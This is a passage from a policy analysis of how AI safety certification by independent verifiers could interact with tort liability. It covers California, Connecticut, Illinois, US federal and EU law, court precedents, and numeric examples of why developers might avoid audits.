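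It might also reduce the conflict of interest. The report suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to IVOs, instead of letting AI companies choose their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random assignment was one of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

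Compulsory standards would also strengthen the reverse effect. A victim who showed that a developer had broken such a standard might be able to rely on California's presumption of carelessness, whereas today she could only cite a departure from a voluntary standard as evidence. None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

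### Connecticut, Congress, Illinois and the European Union

Connecticut's multiyear pilot is the closest American comparison, because its certificates also help a company in court without fully protecting it. Testing the idea this way is sensible, provided the state records which certified systems later cause harm. But the pilot allows at most five verifiers and serious accidents are still rare, so the state may learn more about the cost of audits than about how many accidents they prevent.

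Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to be audited. A state that does this doesn't need to reward developers for being audited, so it can leave victims' rights unchanged.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, as the successor to a draft called the Great American AI Act.

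A federal law like this could affect lawsuits even if it never mentioned immunity. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law can override state law, which includes most tort law. Whether it does depends heavily on the law's wording, as two cases about medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst during heart surgery couldn't bring his state tort claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep her damages after an injection of an FDA-approved drug led to the loss of her arm.

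The device law forbids states from adding different safety requirements, and the Court counted tort duties among them. The drug law has no equivalent clause for prescription medicines. If Congress copied the device wording into a law on AI audits, a federally approved audit could protect a developer as thoroughly as the first version of SB 813 would have. A clause preserving state tort claims would make that much less likely. Wiblin has heard that Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws before its newly elected members take office, and he expects the votes to be hard to get after that.

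The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties. Developers that follow the code can use it to show regulators that they comply with the Act, while others have to show that their own approach is adequate.

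Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act therefore lets a company with a better method ignore the code, as Ball wants, without letting reckless companies opt out of the duty to be safe.

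Signing the code doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits, and ignoring the Act might make those lawsuits easier for plaintiffs to win. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product that breaks mandatory safety rules is presumed defective. Courts haven't yet decided whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory safety rules. If they do, the EU will have a version of the reverse effect without having offered developers immunity in return.

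### Whether to combine certification and liability

Certification and liability can each make up for a weakness in the other. An expert standard would give jurors a starting point for judging whether a developer took enough care. An audit report would show victims, who can't see inside the company, what the developer knew and when. Liability gives developers a reason to go beyond a standard that is out of date.

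Most of these benefits require only the weaker legal effects. Immunity would stop the jury from using the standard to judge the developer at all. The main argument for stronger protection is that developers might otherwise refuse to be audited, and this argument largely fails if audits are compulsory.

The more protection a certificate gives, the more developers gain from weakening the standard. SB 813 requires the agency to consult AI companies, and its working groups must include engineers from competing companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they also know which precautions their employers would rather not pay for. A court's power to reject a low standard matters most here, because a developer gains less from a lenient standard if a jury can disregard it.

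If a victim can use any departure from a standard as evidence of negligence, companies also have a reason to keep standards low. A company helping to write the standard will hesitate to include an ambitious safeguard that it might fail to maintain. California's November report proposes that the state write minimum standards, which would reduce the industry's control if the state had the expertise to write them.

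A developer may avoid an audit because the findings could make it easier to prove negligence. Suppose a developer facing a negligence rule has spent $10m on safety and thinks a victim would have a 40% chance of proving that it should have spent $30m. If losing would mean paying $40m in damages, its expected cost is $26m. An audit would recommend the missing $20m of precautions. Ignoring the report would raise the victim's chance of winning to 90% and the developer's expected cost to $46m, so the developer would follow the advice, at a total cost of $30m. That is $4m more than it expects to pay without an audit, so it has a financial reason not to commission one.

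The audit would be good for society because it would reduce expected harm by $30m. But the developer would be $4m worse off, even before paying the auditor, so it wouldn't commission the audit. This is the problem van der Merwe and colleagues saw with internal research into risks, and AB 1405's detailed reports could make it worse.

A legislature could keep audit findings out of court. Similarly, courts generally don't let a victim use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making them. Keeping the findings out of court would remove the developer's reason to avoid the audit, but also its reason to act on the findings. In the example, the developer could read the report, ignore it and still expect to pay only $26m plus the auditor's fee.

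Compulsory audits are a better answer because a developer can't avoid a report by not requesting one. The developer could still be less frank with the auditor, so the auditor needs a right to see records and interview staff. Where audits remain voluntary, investors might put some pressure on developers. Mondaq's guide advises investors to ask questions when a company has no audit record or hasn't fixed the problems an auditor found.

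**Liability for false certificates.** If a certificate affects what a victim can recover, there is a strong case for letting her sue a verifier that issued it dishonestly. Existing law gives her limited help. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that accountants generally owe no duty of care to outside investors who rely on a careless audit, though they can still be liable for fraud. Courts have been more willing to let people sue over physical injuries. In 1969, a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes carrying the magazine's seal of approval.

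That shopper relied on the seal when she bought the shoes. A stranger harmed by an AI system may never have heard of the certificate, so she would have trouble arguing that it misled her. A statute could remove this obstacle by giving her a direct claim.

Damages don't have to be enormous to deter a verifier from lying. The auditor in the earlier example, which stood to lose a $2m fee, would expect to lose money by issuing a false certificate if it were liable for more than $20m per accident. A legislature could therefore cap the verifier's liability well below $1bn and require it to carry insurance up to the cap.

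Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Exposing small evaluation organizations to $1bn claims for carelessness could drive them out of the market, or lead them to refuse certificates to any system they found difficult to assess. But if they faced no liability for carelessness, they could save money by skipping tests without lying. A lower liability cap for careless errors would preserve some incentive to test properly, and random repeat audits could catch poor work before anyone was hurt.
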